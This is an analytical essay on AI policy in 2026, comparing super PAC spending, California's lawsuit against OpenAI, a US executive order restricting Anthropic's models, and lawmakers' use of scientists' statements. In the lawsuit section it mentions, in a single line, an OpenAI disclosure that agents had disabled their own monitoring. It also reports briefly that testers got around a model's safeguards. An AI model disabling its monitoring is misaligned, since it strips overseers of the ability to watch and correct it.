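American super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Two networks of AI super PACs competed in 2026. Leading the Future supports light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which Anthropic backs, supports stronger safeguards. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million across 68 seats in Congress.

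The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York City. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the total for both sides slightly lower, at $21.3 million, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Bores claimed an effect on attention, the lowest step, when he told Sledge that the money "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

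The industry did no better in November. Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, its largest outlay in a competitive race, and the candidate lost. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that most AI and cryptocurrency money in competitive races went to losing candidates. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures on the same day, so public suspicion of the industry probably mattered more than either network's advertising.

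Public First's $15 million for Bores was a high cost compared with briefings. At an assumed $150,000 each, it would have employed another 100 full-time AI policy advocates for a year. CeSIA's head cites an estimate that the whole United States had about 56 in 2025.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. He accuses the company of misleading the public about safety and calls it a "public nuisance", a legal term for something that endangers the community (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that every major laboratory has found the same problem in its models. The company also said it has strengthened its safeguards and published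 independent reports.

OpenAI made those improvements before the suit, so the suit cannot have caused them. A ruling for California could change the company's conduct without a new law, but the court has not decided anything yet. Much of the evidence Boone describes came from OpenAI, including its October disclosure that agents had disabled their own monitoring. Rules that make companies disclose incidents could therefore help future lawsuits, even if the fines for breaking them are small.

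| Route | Known cost | Result by early December 2026 | Highest step reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | No reliable total | SB 53 in force, RAISE Act signed | Legally binding rule |
| Briefing British legislators | About three advisers for 16 to 20 months | 125 signatures, two debates, no law | Public commitment |
| Campaign spending for stricter rules | About $15 million on the largest race | The candidate lost | Attention |
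| Lawsuits | Unknown | One major suit, no ruling | Place on the agenda |

### Washington's own restrictions

The US government, which rejects international rules, prompted the most abrupt change in the companies' conduct. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order inviting developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before release, mainly to check their hacking abilities. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), the order expressly creates no licensing requirement.

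Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, says this was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted (Stratfor, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026). Anthropic restored its models on 1 July. In August the administration reportedly finished its framework for early access but kept it secret. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

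This was changed conduct, the highest step, and it took less than a month. None of the four alternative routes produced it either.

The immediate cause of the order to Anthropic was a report, apparently from Amazon, that testers had got around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, said the method could produce a working cyberweapon. Anthropic said the method had revealed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary because the government used no formal test or agreed threshold.

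A grudge against Anthropic may also have contributed. In February, during the dispute over the company's Pentagon contract, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models, as R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* recounts. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. But a grudge does not explain the pressure on OpenAI two weeks later.

Concern about hacking explains both. An earlier version of Mythos had alarmed governments that spring, and Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) says that a visible threat, public outcry and companies willing to cooperate had created a rare opportunity for policy. CeSIA's head concedes that Mythos and the White House meeting that followed may have done more to raise political awareness of cyberattacks than all civil society groups combined. Officials were still divided. Trump had declined to sign an earlier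 draft with a 90-day review, and in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a commentator who opposed the order considered the final text a surprising win for the administration's safety wing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also called that month for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, though with protection against arbitrary decisions.

None of these accounts credits a scientists' statement or a UN meeting. The summits may still have contributed a little through CAISI, the testing office that grew out of the Bletchley process. Anthropic and OpenAI had let CAISI examine their models before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank. The June order extended that arrangement, which is easier than creating a new one. CAISI's tests do not appear to have influenced the order to Anthropic.

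Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, pointed out that the naval arms race after the First World War stopped only in 1922, once Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more ships. What happened in June 2026 fits his view that governments act when their own interests change. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a Chatham House paper, fits the events less well. It predicted that a crisis would make global coordination possible, but this alarm led to national control. The measures also leave out much of what worries the advocates. CeSIA's head complains that the executive order does not address loss of control, and outsiders cannot check a framework that has not been published.

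### Do lawmakers use the scientists' texts?

Defenders of statements and summits reply that the routes help one another, because lawmakers use the wording, definitions and credibility that scientists supply. In *The World Is Trying to Govern AI*, Oweke credits the Bletchley Declaration with giving governments a shared vocabulary for frontier risks. If the defenders are right, legislatures should be using the scientists' texts.

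The clearest example is ControlAI. The statement that British parliamentarians sign begins by reporting that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", a phrase from the 2023 extinction statement. The strategist behind the briefings says the 2023 statement is the evidence they share most often, but worries that it is ageing and that its signatories have become less outspoken. ControlAI accuses others of avoiding plain speech, but it relies on the 2023 statement because, without it, three unknown advisers would have had to ask MPs to trust them.

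There is good evidence that international texts indirectly shaped the reasoning behind California's SB 53. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and the legislature praises their principles in the opening findings of SB 53. Their report cites the International AI Safety Report and similarly divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, worked on both reports. The legislature also notes in the findings that leading developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, as sixteen companies had promised to do at Seoul. But the international texts did not create the demand for the law, since the legislature was already considering SB 1047 months before the Seoul summit, and Anthropic had published a framework in 2023.

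In Canada, one ControlAI employee met about 100 lawmakers in nine months. ControlAI (2026) reports that Parliament then held hearings on superintelligence, with witnesses including Tegmark and Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. The briefings seem to have secured the hearings, where legislators could question the better-known advocates. In the United States, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make developers test models for loss of control before release. The scientists address the same subject, but that alone is weak evidence that they influenced the bill, because the senators could have got the idea from the laboratories' own tests.

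These examples make a stronger case for some venues than for others. Lawmakers and their advisers used a one-sentence statement and an expert report. The red lines call could not have influenced SB 53, because the legislature had passed the bill nine days before the campaign launched, and the British statement does not mention the call. CeSIA's head counts more than 200 calls for "red lines" among the 1,534 submissions to the Global Dialogue, but only about 7% of submissions raised anything like loss of control, so the phrase has spread much further than the fear behind it. The one-sentence statement achieved a lot for the effort, since it took a few weeks to write and campaigners still use it three years later. The case for UN meetings has to rest on something else, such as the official standing they give a warning.

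### Different opponents

The routes are hard to rank because advocates faced different opposition on each. At the UN, they faced the US government. In California they faced industry lobbyists, but the legislature had authority over companies based in the state. British MPs could sign ControlAI's statement with little consequence for anyone, whereas Bores faced a network with roughly $100 million. State laws might look less effective if the White House had been able to veto them, and the UN might look better if the advocates' main opponent there had been California's governor.

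Many advocates could not have switched to election spending, lawsuits or state lobbying. CeSIA and most of the red lines campaign's diplomats could not have spent money on American elections, because American law bars foreigners from doing so. Only a public official could have sued OpenAI on California's behalf. A former president who can get a meeting at the UN may have no contacts in New York's state government.

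ControlAI could test part of the reply directly. It could show the extinction statement at a randomly chosen half of its briefings and compare how many lawmakers in each group agree to support regulation. If the statement raised the share who agree from 35% to 50%, about 330 briefings would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold. ControlAI had already briefed 279 lawmakers by March 2026.
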